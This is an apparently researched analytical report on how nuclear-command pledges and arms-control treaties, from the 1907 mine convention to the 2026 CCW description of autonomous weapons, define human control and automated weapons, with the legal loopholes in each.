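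The United States explained its position on the nuclear resolution jointly with Britain and France. Its best-known objection, that UN action risked "creating a global governance regime" for AI, was about the broader resolution. The American vote does not mean that the United States withdrew its earlier pledges, since a government can oppose a UN text and keep its own policy. It does show that the United States did not want the Assembly to demand such a policy of all states.

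Some governments that shared the concern had reservations about the resolution. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between the risks of AI and its opportunities. Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought it neglected the specific problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. It abstained on the paragraph about technical limitations, which it said seemed to mix general digital risks with those specific to AI. Egypt also voted in favour but regretted that negotiators had weakened the text to win over nuclear-armed states, which then rejected it.

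### Where Russia and China stand

The resolution notes pledges by China, the United States, France and Britain, but none by Russia, the fifth nuclear power recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but does not specify how far software may shape or transmit that decision. Russia is also more optimistic than most states about AI in weapons. Its delegate, speaking on the broader resolution, said the technology could make errors and miscalculation less likely (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025).

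In the 2024 statement, China accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it did not vote for a resolution that would extend that control to the systems around the decision.

At a UN exchange in Geneva in June 2026, many participants stressed that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The UN General Assembly had also placed the nuclear question on the agenda of the session that opened in September. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the 2025 resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states.

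### Would Perimeter keep the promises?

Russia has made none of these promises, but Perimeter is a useful test of their wording because it has a human crew and automates much of the process around that crew. The table assumes that the crew exists and can refuse to launch.

| Promise | Decision to launch | Sending and carrying out the order | Warning | Would Perimeter satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
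| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Covered, as "informing" the decision | Doubtful |
| United States and China, 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probably |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Covered where AI is used | Covered where AI is used | Not mentioned | Probably, and it would not apply without AI |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered only by implication | Arguable |

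The American and Chinese formula is the easiest to satisfy. An officer who launches the command rockets while free to refuse has decided to use nuclear weapons. A government could even defend a version of Perimeter with no crew by arguing that its leaders made the decision when they switched the system on and set its conditions. If a decision made in advance counts, "human control over the decision" excludes very little. The same ambiguity affects conventional weapons that carry a stored target profile.

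Under the 2022 wording, the command rockets are a smaller problem than the sensors. Every modern force relays orders by machine, and requiring a person at each radio link would be unreasonable. But Perimeter's officers depend on automatic sensors to detect a nuclear attack, and apparently nobody else assesses the readings. That is hard to reconcile with human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing a decision. Russia could reply that the officers are involved because they read the instruments before they act. The phrase is loose enough to allow this reading, which would also permit a warning network whose officers accepted whatever appeared on their screens.

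The American provision applies only to systems that use AI, so it would not cover a Perimeter that ran on fixed rules, however little its crew had to do. If Perimeter did use AI, the officers' act of launching would probably count as a positive human action, but someone would still have to show that the software had not weakened the checks on whether an order was genuine.

The UN wording applies to old technology as well as new, so it would cover Perimeter as built in 1985. The officers control the launch, but it is less clear who exercises "oversight". The leaders can presumably withdraw their permission while the links work. Once the links fail, which is the situation Perimeter was built for, nobody outside the bunker can correct the officers or call them off.

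If Russia replaced the rules that interpret Perimeter's sensor data with a machine-learning model, the crew in the bunker would keep the same authority, so the system would satisfy the American and Chinese formula as well as it did before. It might also comply with the UN's request that AI not initiate decisions, because an officer would still take the final step. Only the 2022 pledge, which uses the word "informing", plainly covers the change, and Russia did not join it.

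A tighter promise could specify when a person must decide and what that person must be able to check. For example, it could require a person to decide after the apparent attack, based on at least some evidence from outside the system that reports it. A British submarine commander who listens for radio broadcasts before opening the prime minister's letter could meet that standard. Perimeter's officers would also decide after the apparent attack, but with their communication links down, they might have only the system's own sensors to consult.

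## How earlier arms treaties defined automated weapons

A treaty that bans or limits hardware has to define that hardware, whereas governments could promise human control of nuclear weapons without defining any machine. Negotiators have written several such definitions for weapons that act by themselves or use technology nobody has built yet. The oldest dates from 1907 and covers sea mines.

### The 1907 rules on contact mines

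Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, trace the first rules to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, when unrestricted use of mines endangered merchant ships. This led to Hague Convention VIII, which regulates "automatic contact mines", meaning mines that explode when a ship touches them. According to its preamble, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, it was "impossible to forbid the employment" of these mines, so the convention aims to restrict them instead.

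The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines required a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour after its user lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless if it broke loose, and a torpedo if it missed. The rules allowed these weapons to act without their users but limited how long they could do so. The ICRC proposes similar limits on duration and area for autonomous weapons.

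Countries whose existing mines could not meet the new standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", without a deadline. Another article banned laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping commercial shipping, so a government could avoid the ban by claiming any other purpose. Robertson explains in *Modern Technology and the Law of Armed Conflict at Sea* that the main naval powers accepted the technical rules because loose mines and stray torpedoes threatened their own ships too, and because they already knew how to disarm these weapons.

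The parties to the 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines expected its rules to become outdated, so they limited it to an initial seven years and promised to reopen the subject six months before that period ended. The convention took effect in January 1910, so the review fell due in mid-1916, when many of the parties were at war with one another. The peace conference that might have replaced the rules never met. Sweden later proposed a protocol on naval mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) but found little support.

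By then the convention's limit to "contact" mines had become a serious gap. Later mines respond to a ship's magnetic field, its noise or the pressure it creates in the water, without being touched. Read strictly, the convention does not cover these mines, as *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) acknowledges, but it was still the only treaty that directly regulated naval mines. The ICRC's legal casebook calls the rules obsolete in its entry *Submarine mine*.

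Letts is less dismissive, because lawyers have drawn broader principles from the convention and from custom. A navy may use mines only for a legitimate military purpose. It must keep some control over them or be able to make them safe, give notice of minefields, and record where the mines are so that someone can clear them later. The International Court of Justice has affirmed these principles in several cases, beginning with a 1949 judgment about mines in the Corfu Channel. Nasu and Letts conclude that the law now depends much more on how a navy uses a mine than on how the mine works. The rules therefore still apply even though their definition is out of date, but broad principles leave a government more room to argue than a one-hour limit does.

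### A mine that fired a torpedo

The American CAPTOR mine, short for "encapsulated torpedo", differed greatly from the 1907 design. An aircraft or submarine laid it in deep water, where its container floated above an anchor at a preset depth. According to Military Periscope, the container held a Mark 46 torpedo, a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures. When the system classified a contact as an enemy submarine within range, it released the torpedo, which homed in on the target.

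CAPTOR's users chose an area of sea and a set of target sounds, much as a Harpy's users choose a patrol area and a library of radar signals. The weapon then detected and attacked targets itself, and Robertson accepts that nobody controlled it once it was in the water.

Robertson tested CAPTOR against each rule that might apply:

- The rules on contact mines did not apply, because a submarine did not have to touch CAPTOR to set it off.
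- The rule on torpedoes did apply, and CAPTOR met it. American torpedoes sink and become harmless at the end of their run.
- The general ban on indiscriminate weapons did not rule it out either. CAPTOR's sensors recognised the signatures of enemy submarines, and depth limits kept the torpedo away from ships on the surface.

The last of these conclusions depends on how well the sensors worked, and Robertson gives no error rates. Several navies may operate the same type of submarine, and a neutral country's boat could sound much like an enemy's. A treaty that required evidence of how reliably a mine recognised its targets would have addressed this risk directly. Hague VIII did not address this reliability, because it defined mines by a trigger that CAPTOR did not use.

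The torpedo rule has held up better but has a similar weakness. Nasu and Letts point out that it is unclear when a self-guiding underwater vehicle has "missed" its target. If it can turn round and search again, its owner could claim that it has not missed until its battery runs out. They also expect lawyers to treat a single-use vehicle as a torpedo, but probably not one that its owner can recover and reuse. A navy might then avoid the rule by designing its weapon to return if it finds no target.

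The United States has since returned to the idea with Hammerhead, which Marine Technology News describes as a deep-water mine that can detect and classify submarines and engage them with a newer torpedo. If its makers replaced a library of signatures with a neural network, its status under the 1907 treaty would not change.

### Mines defined by their victims

*Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the United Nations' CCW defines mines on land differently, as munitions placed on or near the ground and meant to explode because of the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle. The protocol expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea, so it does not cover CAPTOR. Even without that exclusion, CAPTOR's status would be debatable, because a passing submarine caused it to launch a torpedo rather than explode in place.

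This definition depends on who sets off the weapon. The protocol has a separate category, "other devices", for hand-placed munitions that a person fires directly or by remote control, or that go off after a set time. The same explosive charge can therefore be a mine when a passer-by triggers it and an "other device" when a soldier does. The definition of a mine applies whether the sensor is a pressure plate, a tripwire or a camera running image-recognition software, as long as the victim's presence causes the explosion.

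That is probably why the wording has lasted. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines adopted it almost unchanged, and the ICRC argues that the definition covers improvised mines as well as factory-made ones. During the negotiations, governments rejected an amendment about improvised mines because they thought the definition already included them.

The 1997 treaty made an important change by dropping "primarily" from the 1996 protocol's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The protocol had defined such a mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, which allowed a government to argue that a mine had some other main purpose. A small qualification about purpose can greatly weaken a clear test based on what a weapon does.

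The protocol also shows that a broad definition can work without a complete ban. An anti-personnel mine that does not destroy or deactivate itself must lie in a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. A mine that throws its fragments in one direction may be left unfenced for up to 72 hours if it is right beside the unit that placed it and soldiers keep civilians away. These rules already set conditions of time, place and supervision for a weapon that fires without a human command.

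### Cluster munitions: an exemption for automation

In cluster munitions, automatic targeting helped a weapon escape a ban. A cluster munition scatters many small explosives over an area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) banned them but exempted any munition that had all of these features:

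- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to "detect and engage a single target object";
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself;
- each can also deactivate itself electronically, for example when its battery runs down.

*Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how sensor-fuzed submunitions work. A shell, rocket or bomb releases them above the target area, usually at a preset height. A parachute or small wings slow each one and make it spin at an angle, so that its sensors sweep the ground in a tightening spiral as it falls. The warhead fires only if something matches the stored target profile. It sends a metal slug at more than two kilometres a second into the top of the vehicle, where the armour is usually thinnest.

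The submunitions in the 155 BONUS artillery shell measure an object's shape with a laser scanner and its heat with an infrared sensor. They reject any object that is too tall, too low or too wide, or that has the wrong heat signature. Early-warning networks similarly check satellite and radar data against each other, but the submunitions finish their check within seconds and no officer reviews the result.

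The exemption fits the treaty's purpose, because a submunition that attacks one vehicle does not saturate an area with explosions, and one that destroys or deactivates itself is less likely to injure someone later. But the convention sets no standard for distinguishing an armoured vehicle from a bus, which is also a "single target object". Jenzen-Jones reports that older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

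The exemption's numerical limits restrict weapons more than its reference to sensors does. The American CBU-105 bomb carries 40 small warheads that each search for a vehicle. It has the automatic targeting that the exemption requires but far too many warheads to qualify. In April 2003 American forces used 16 of these bombs, which together carried 640 warheads, against Iraqi troops and vehicles along a four-kilometre ridge near Kirkuk. The United States has not joined the convention. A party to it could still use the BONUS shell, which releases only two submunitions.

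The UN negotiators' draft of June 2026, as quoted by Sari, described autonomous weapons as those that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The 2008 treaty exempted some submunitions for having a very similar ability. The two texts are compatible, since the treaty addresses unexploded bombs and the draft addresses human control, but a government could cite the treaty as evidence that automatic targeting makes weapons more humane. That argument is fair for a shell that searches a small area for a few seconds, but much weaker for a weapon that searches for hours.

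The 2008 convention also excludes munitions designed "exclusively for an air defence role", which is a precedent for Czechia's request to leave air defence out of the UN description. The word "exclusively" should prevent a government from exempting a weapon that can also attack targets on the ground.

### Missile defence and "other physical principles"

A minor rule in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building automatic or semi-automatic equipment to reload their launchers quickly. The treaty's negotiators had more trouble with technology that did not exist yet, such as lasers that might destroy missiles in flight.

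The ABM Treaty defined an ABM system by its function, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and described such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. It allowed a small number of fixed sites on land and banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A separate agreed statement said that if systems "based on other physical principles" were created in the future, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement.

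For more than a decade this caused little trouble. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a large programme of missile defence research, including work on weapons that might operate in space. In October 1985 his administration argued that the treaty allowed it to develop and test these weapons in space.

Supporters of the broad reading argued that the treaty's definition listed the components of 1972, so the ban on space-based systems covered only those components. They also argued that if the definition had included lasers, the treaty would have restricted them anyway, and the statement about other physical principles would have been pointless. On this reading, the two governments had to discuss such weapons only before deploying them.

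Critics, including Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, replied that the word "currently" showed that the listed components were only examples. On their reading, the definition covered anything that served as a missile defence, so the ban on space-based testing applied to lasers too. The agreed statement still had a purpose, because it governed new technology at the fixed land sites where the treaty otherwise allowed development. The broad reading would have been an odd bargain for either side, because it would have banned testing an ordinary interceptor in space but allowed testing a laser designed to replace it.

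The critics had the better case. The Reagan administration kept to the narrow reading in practice but insisted that the broad one was legally correct. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected the broad reading in 1987, and President Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to the narrow one in 1993. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

The functional definition would have covered lasers by itself. But the treaty also included a list of current technology and a special provision for future technology, which together gave lawyers a reason to claim that the main rules covered only the technology of 1972. A clause on AI in a weapons treaty could give lawyers a similar argument if it implied that the ordinary rules did not already apply to weapons that use AI.

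### Armed drones as cruise missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American senators examined the treaty with the ABM dispute in mind, and some asked whether it would cover missiles armed with lasers or other future weapons. In May 1988 the two governments exchanged notes confirming that it would. The Senate also attached a condition to stop later presidents from departing from the interpretation it had approved.

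These precautions dealt with what a missile might carry, but the later difficulty was over what counted as a missile. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that sustains flight through the use of aerodynamic lift" over most of its path, and it covered those launched from the ground to deliver weapons. It did not mention stored maps or any other method of guidance, or whether the vehicle would come back.

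The American Predator and Reaper drones fit those words well. They have no one on board, fly on wings, take off from the ground and carry weapons, and a Reaper can fly well over 500 kilometres. Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty with them. The State Department replied that the treaty restricted missiles, which make a one-way trip, and that drones are reusable aircraft that return to base.

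The literal text of the treaty supported Russia's charge, but the American reply fits the ordinary meaning of "missile" better. While Russia pressed the charge, it was developing armed drones of its own, and the United States was accusing it of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. The two governments never settled the dispute, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

A one-way attack drone is much harder to exclude. Russia has launched the Geran-2, a propeller-driven drone with a warhead in its body, at Ukraine since 2022, and its reported range is well above 500 kilometres. The treaty's negotiators did not have cheap propeller drones in mind, but the Geran-2 would have met the INF definition even on the American reading, because the definition described how a vehicle flew and what it was for. It would have applied equally to a drone flying to fixed coordinates and one searching for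 its own target.

### When a government reclassifies drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, also founded in 1987, avoided the INF Treaty's problem by naming drones. It is an arrangement rather than a treaty, and its members, now 35 supplier countries, aim to restrain exports of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and expressly includes cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. Members are supposed to approve these exports only rarely.

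A Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms, which plainly puts it in that category. This classification became inconvenient for the United States as China and other countries sold armed drones to buyers the United States had turned away. It asked the other members to relax the rule for slower drones, but the regime works by consensus and they did not agree.

In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category. The change covered the Reaper, which reaches about 440, but not most jet-powered cruise missiles, such as the Tomahawk, which flies at about 880. In September 2025 the United States went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft.

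There is a reasonable case for the change. A Reaper is slow and easy for modern air defences to shoot down, and it is used more like a remotely piloted aircraft than a missile. But the regime was concerned with what a vehicle could carry and how far, and neither has changed. The numbers in the definition were as clear in 2025 as in 1987, and anyone could check a drone against them. Even so, one member changed how it applied them to its own exports without persuading any of the others.

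## The UN working description of an autonomous weapon, September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which the 128 parties to the CCW discuss autonomous weapons, adopted the UN's description of such a weapon by consensus on 4 September 2026. The description is paragraph 25 of the group's report on three years of work. Unlike earlier arms treaties, it binds no state, but the United States, Russia and China did not block it.

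The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, repeatedly called paragraph 25 a "working characterization" rather than a definition. It determines which weapons the prohibitions and restrictions proposed in the report's other paragraphs would cover if states turned them into rules, but it does not itself ban or permit anything.

The public record of the final week consists mostly of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of speech-recognition transcripts. The UN warns that they are not official records, so quotations from delegates may contain small errors.

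### The wording

Sari quotes the opening of the adopted paragraph in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on an international law blog. It has four parts:

- The system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The parts need not share a casing, so a launcher, a radar on another vehicle and a distant computer could form one system.
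- It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It must be able to do all three.
- It can do this "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It can do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

None of this mentions AI. Chile's delegate welcomed that, and Bulgaria's praised the text as "technology agnostic".

Three subparagraphs qualify the opening. Subparagraph (a) has two sentences with opposite effects. In the draft of 31 August, one sentence kept a system within the description even if a human being had designed, programmed or otherwise determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The other, called the exclusion here, removed a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determined the specific target or specific group of targets. The chair was still quoting the key words of both sentences on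 the last day.

Subparagraph (b) concerns effects. In the August draft, a lethal system remained covered even when used only to injure people or damage objects. Subparagraph (c) lets states revise the description later, and the August draft expressly allowed them to add or remove types of weapon.

### Two years of drafting

The November 2024 draft covered systems that could "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. It would have covered a weapon that only chose among objects its crew had already identified. During 2025 the group argued over whether identification should be a separate requirement. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a note the chair circulated that September about the critical functions.

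By December the draft required all three functions. Norway called this "a big concession", because each added requirement leaves more weapons outside the description. It accepted the change partly because the same draft made clear that a system still counted if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. Subparagraph (a) of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's running draft, had only that one sentence, with no exclusion.

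The exclusion was added in 2026. According to Pakistan, the exclusion in the chair's March version applied when the people responsible for an attack chose "the specific target or targets". The June draft widened this to a "group of targets". Norway called the June draft "a marked step back".

The description of the human role also changed. Under the December wording, the system had to act without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. The adopted wording refers only to intervention by a human being who operates the system, so a government could try to argue that a lesser act, such as keeping a radar switched on, counts as intervention.

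Another phrase, "functionally integrated", which described how a weapon's components had to be connected, lasted until the final week. Russia wanted the description to cover systems whose sensors, command equipment and weapons were in separate places. Israel feared that the phrase would also cover outside sources of information that were not really part of the weapon, and the United States said it "really doesn't work for us". On 31 August the chair replaced it with "operate together", which he said conveyed the same meaning in simpler language. The United Arab Emirates thought the older phrase was more precise.

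Lethality was harder to settle. The group's mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, but the opening of the June draft referred to killing only in that name. Russia proposed "causing death to a person", while India, Israel and South Korea were among those that wanted "with lethal force". Panama objected that the laws of war do not define lethal force, and asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would fall outside the description. Brazil suggested "physical force" and Switzerland just "force".

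According to the United Nations transcript, the chair was still excluding paragraph 25 from the paragraph-by-paragraph reading on 3 September. The adopted phrase about loss of life matches none of those proposals. Its wording comes from subparagraph (b), but its substance is closer to what Russia wanted than to what Brazil or Switzerland wanted.

South Africa proposed that the description require a system to be able to "positively identify" its target, to make identification more certain. Norway sympathised but pointed out that the change would have the opposite effect, because the description would no longer cover weapons too crude to identify anything reliably, which are more worrying than those that can.

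### Weapons already in service

China argued that the discussion should not include technologies that had existed for a long time, or weapons that international law already regulated. It asked the group to delete the sentence about potential targets because it worried that the sentence could cover ordinary missiles.

According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 31 August, Czechia's delegate warned against a description that would automatically cover defences working "under strict time constraints", such as missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles. Czechia wanted to consider what people and machines each do in a particular situation as well as how a system is built. It also wanted to keep the distinction between people setting criteria for targets and people determining a specific target.

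That distinction does not exclude a Phalanx in automatic mode, because its crew sets only criteria. To keep such guns out, Czechia would have needed an express exemption like the one for air defence munitions in the cluster munitions convention.

Norway answered that including close-in guns would do no harm, because they "do not raise particular concerns" about human judgement and control, and later rules could treat them leniently. The ICRC gives the same reason for preferring a wide definition. This requires trusting that the later rules will be lenient, and a government that relies on such guns has an obvious reason to want them exempted before it accepts a wide definition.

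India and Israel proposed another way to narrow the text, by replacing "can" with "designed to". Israel pointed out that other weapons definitions in the CCW depend on design. India said the change was not a red line, and distinguished its wording from "primarily designed to", which had caused disputes over the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons. China went further, proposing to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a device that marks or lights up targets, which might kill someone in extreme circumstances.

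The chair replied by citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun of the Second World War, which proved extremely effective against tanks. Norway added that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove", and that most weapons are built to cause some physical effect rather than specifically to kill people. China's proposal could therefore have exempted a weapon that attacks tanks with their crews inside.

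The chair and Norway had the better argument, because any test of purpose is hard to verify. The 1997 mine ban dropped the word "primarily" for a similar reason. China's example of a marking device is a fair objection to a test based only on capability, but subparagraph (c) would let states exempt such devices by name.

On the last afternoon, the chair put this outcome on record in a formal session. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The description does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to make it do so but did not adopt them. He also addressed an objection that he and Norway had made to earlier wording, that nobody can know whether a weapon will kill until someone has fired it. The description requires that a system be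 able to kill, not that any particular attack does so.

### Brazil's proposal on time and circumstances

Brazil said that negotiators had written the exclusion to cover fire-and-forget missiles, which find their targets without further help from the crew. These missiles search only briefly, so their operators have a good idea of what will be there when the missiles strike. But the wording would also exclude a loitering munition that was directed at a specific target and then searched for "hours or even days". By the time it struck, the situation might have changed completely.

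Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland agreed that the existing wording left a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and further a weapon travels. The earlier example of an anti-ship missile with a two-hour delay illustrates this.

The chair tried a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can specify exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. India thought that even cruise missiles might count as autonomous weapons under this wording, and Britain had the same worry about mines and guided munitions. Britain preferred "circumstances", the United States suggested "the timing of the attack", and South Korea wanted to say "anticipated" circumstances because battlefields change.

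Delegates disagreed about whether the addition would widen or narrow the exclusion. Nigeria feared that it would widen it. Türkiye opposed the addition because it would narrow the exclusion, and Pakistan supported it for the same reason. Their reading was correct, since a system that must meet two conditions to be excluded is less likely to be excluded than one that must meet only the first. Bangladesh thought the added condition might be too easy to meet, because an operator could authorise a long window and leave the timing of the strike within it to the weapon.

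Singapore and India argued that limits on time and area belonged in the report's later paragraphs on control, which already mentioned duration and geographical scope. But those paragraphs apply only to weapons that paragraph 25 covers. If the exclusion removes a weapon that searches for a long time, the limits on how long it may search do not apply to it. France replied that the laws of war apply to every weapon, so an excluded one is not in a legal void. That is correct, but the new text was meant to make those laws more specific for weapons that search by themselves.

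In his statement on the last day, the chair explained the exclusion only by who had determined the target and did not mention time or circumstances. The cautious reading is that a weapon can be excluded even if people determine neither the time nor the circumstances.

### What counts as a specific group

The exclusion covers a "specific group of targets" as well as a single target, and delegates disagreed over how large or vague a group could be. The ICRC warned on 31 August that the phrase could mean a class, "such as tanks in general". A weapon that attacked any tank it found would then fall outside the description because a person had specified tanks as its target. Pakistan also argued that one sentence of subparagraph (a) could undo the other, because armed forces usually define groups of targets by their characteristics.

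The ICRC, Brazil, Bangladesh, Austria and others wanted to change "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each object in the group. Russia refused because it wanted a weapon to be able to treat the whole group as its target, without anyone having to single out each member. The chair kept the existing wording, explaining that the alternative would make the word "group" pointless because the text could just as well refer to specific targets.

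On the last day, he recorded his understanding that a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, "for example, a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category or class does not qualify if the system itself decides which objects within it to identify, select and engage. This compromise kept the wording Russia preferred but added an interpretation that addresses the ICRC's example of the tanks.

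The chair then invited comments, and no delegation disputed what he had said. Only Türkiye spoke, recording its view that the paragraph was "descriptive" and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. The lack of objection gives the understandings some weight, but they are not part of paragraph 25. Arguments over the negotiating record of the ABM Treaty went on for years, even though that treaty was binding and its record was much fuller.

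### Sari's criticisms and the ICRC's defence

Sari calls the paragraph "a mixed success", and disagrees with the chair that the new phrase "operating together" means the same as the older "functionally integrated". Functionally integrated components normally need each other, as a missile needs a launcher. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the older phrase would have left the station out. The new phrase suggests a looser connection.

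This matters most for networks. One sensor may find a possible target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and whichever weapon is closest may fire. Different equipment may fill each role the next time. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

He also argues that the word "capable" could make the description cover individual components of a network merely because they might contribute to an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are parties to the protocol to review the legality of new weapons, and they might then have to review sensors and software that are not weapons. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the group intended it.

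The concern about changing combinations is persuasive. The concern about single components is weaker, because the text describes a combination "that is capable" of the three functions, and a sensor alone is not capable of them. Australia also said during the talks that the group did not aim to cover decision-support systems that only provide information to an autonomous weapon. But that was one delegation's view, and the paragraph contains no such exemption.

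In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft paragraph "a workable and principled definition" and the foundation for everything after it, and urged states not to weaken it or narrow its scope. The ICRC was defending the draft as it stood before the final week, when its opening did not yet mention loss of life. It had accepted the exclusion as part of a package but told the meeting that the text could not "be diluted any further". Its defence therefore supports the paragraph's general approach more than the exact wording that states adopted.

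### Paragraph 25 applied to existing systems

The table takes the chair's understandings as correct and leaves aside, for the moment, whether the CCW applies to nuclear weapons.

| System | Can it identify, select and engage by itself? | Do people determine the specific target or group? | Does paragraph 25 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident II | No, it only steers to set points | Yes | No |
| Missile locked on after launch | Yes | Usually, but it depends on the shot | Not on a short shot; arguable on a long one |
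| Harpy | Yes | No, they set an area and a library of signals | Yes |
| Phalanx | Yes, in automatic mode | No, they set ranges of speed and heading | Yes |
| Interceptor that can strike only uncrewed warheads | Yes | No | Probably not, if its use cannot kill anyone |
| Warning network | No, it has no weapon | Not applicable | No, unless it operates together with one |
| Perimeter | No, it does not choose targets | Yes | No |

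The paragraph's opening depends on what a system can do, but its exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. A Harpoon that locks on after launch fits the opening because it can pick out a ship by itself, but the exclusion may apply to one launch and not the next. A government that reviews the missile before buying it cannot know how every crew will use it, so a careful one would treat it as covered.

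The long shot is arguable because of the word "determine". The crew in the two-hour example had one warship in mind, so their government could say that they determined the target at launch. A critic could answer that they determined only a description and an area, because the missile would probably meet another ship first. The chair's understandings support the critic if the crew were content to hit any ship of that type. They do not settle the case if the crew wanted one particular ship and had little chance of hitting it, though Brazil's condition would have helped to settle it.

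A bomb that scatters small seekers over a column of tanks is easier to classify. The crew have identified a particular formation, which is almost exactly the chair's example, so the working description does not cover the bomb, even though each seeker picks its own tank.

The Harpy falls within the description, because the signals in its library are only characteristics of potential targets. Its user might still try to claim the exclusion in a narrower case. If intelligence officers had located five radars belonging to one air-defence unit and loaded only the signals of those five, the attack's planners could say that they had identified a particular formation. But if another radar in the patrol area used the same signals, the Harpy could not tell it apart from the five.

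The description also covers the Phalanx, despite Czechia's appeal. The Phalanx mostly attacks uncrewed missiles, but its 20-millimetre gun can kill the crew of an aircraft. Because the description depends on what a weapon can do, the gun is still covered when it is switched to manual mode. It is also covered when a sailor watches it in automatic mode and could stop it, since it can fire without the sailor doing anything. The same reasoning applies to Patriot if, as some accounts hold, it can open fire without further human action.

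An interceptor built only to destroy ballistic warheads is the main test of the description's words about loss of life. Because nobody is aboard a warhead, an interceptor that could hit nothing else and harm nobody nearby would not be capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. Subparagraph (b) would not bring it within the description, at least in its August wording, which dealt with lethal systems used in a non-lethal way.

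Few real interceptors are likely to be that harmless. The paragraph does not require the people killed to be inside the target, so a government could hardly ignore debris that falls on a town. Moscow's A-135 interceptors, if they carry nuclear warheads as Western analysts believe, are lethal whatever they are aimed at.

A software filter would not be a reliable safeguard either. A filter that accepted only objects faster than 2 kilometres a second would reject every military aircraft in service, but it would accept a capsule bringing astronauts home. Such a capsule enters the atmosphere at nearly 8 kilometres a second, slightly faster than an intercontinental warhead. An engineer could also remove the filter in an update, and paragraph 25 does not settle whether a system is "capable" of something that its current software prevents.

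A warning network has no weapon, so by itself it is not covered. Officers and leaders must also act on its data before any attack. A sensor that directly serves an automatic weapon may be covered. The Don-2N radar and the A-135 interceptors it guides plainly operate together. The satellites that helped alert Patriot batteries in 1991 are a less clear case, because a battery could detect and engage a missile without them. Like Sari's weather station, they would probably not have counted as "functionally integrated", but they might count as "operating together".

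Perimeter falls outside the description for two reasons. In the best-informed accounts, its crew must act before it can launch, and people chose the missiles' targets long before. The second reason would exclude even a crewless version, which would determine whether and when to start a nuclear attack but would not identify or select targets, because planners had already done so. Brazil's condition would probably not have changed this. It would have narrowed an exclusion, but a crewless Perimeter does not meet the opening of the description, which covers only machines that select what to attack.

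### Does the convention reach nuclear weapons?

The December 2025 draft began with the words "within the scope of the application of the CCW", in brackets to show that states had not agreed on them. The United States and South Africa kept the phrase in the proposed wordings they read out on 31 August 2026. A week after the report's adoption, the chair described paragraph 25 as a characterization "within the framework of the CCW".

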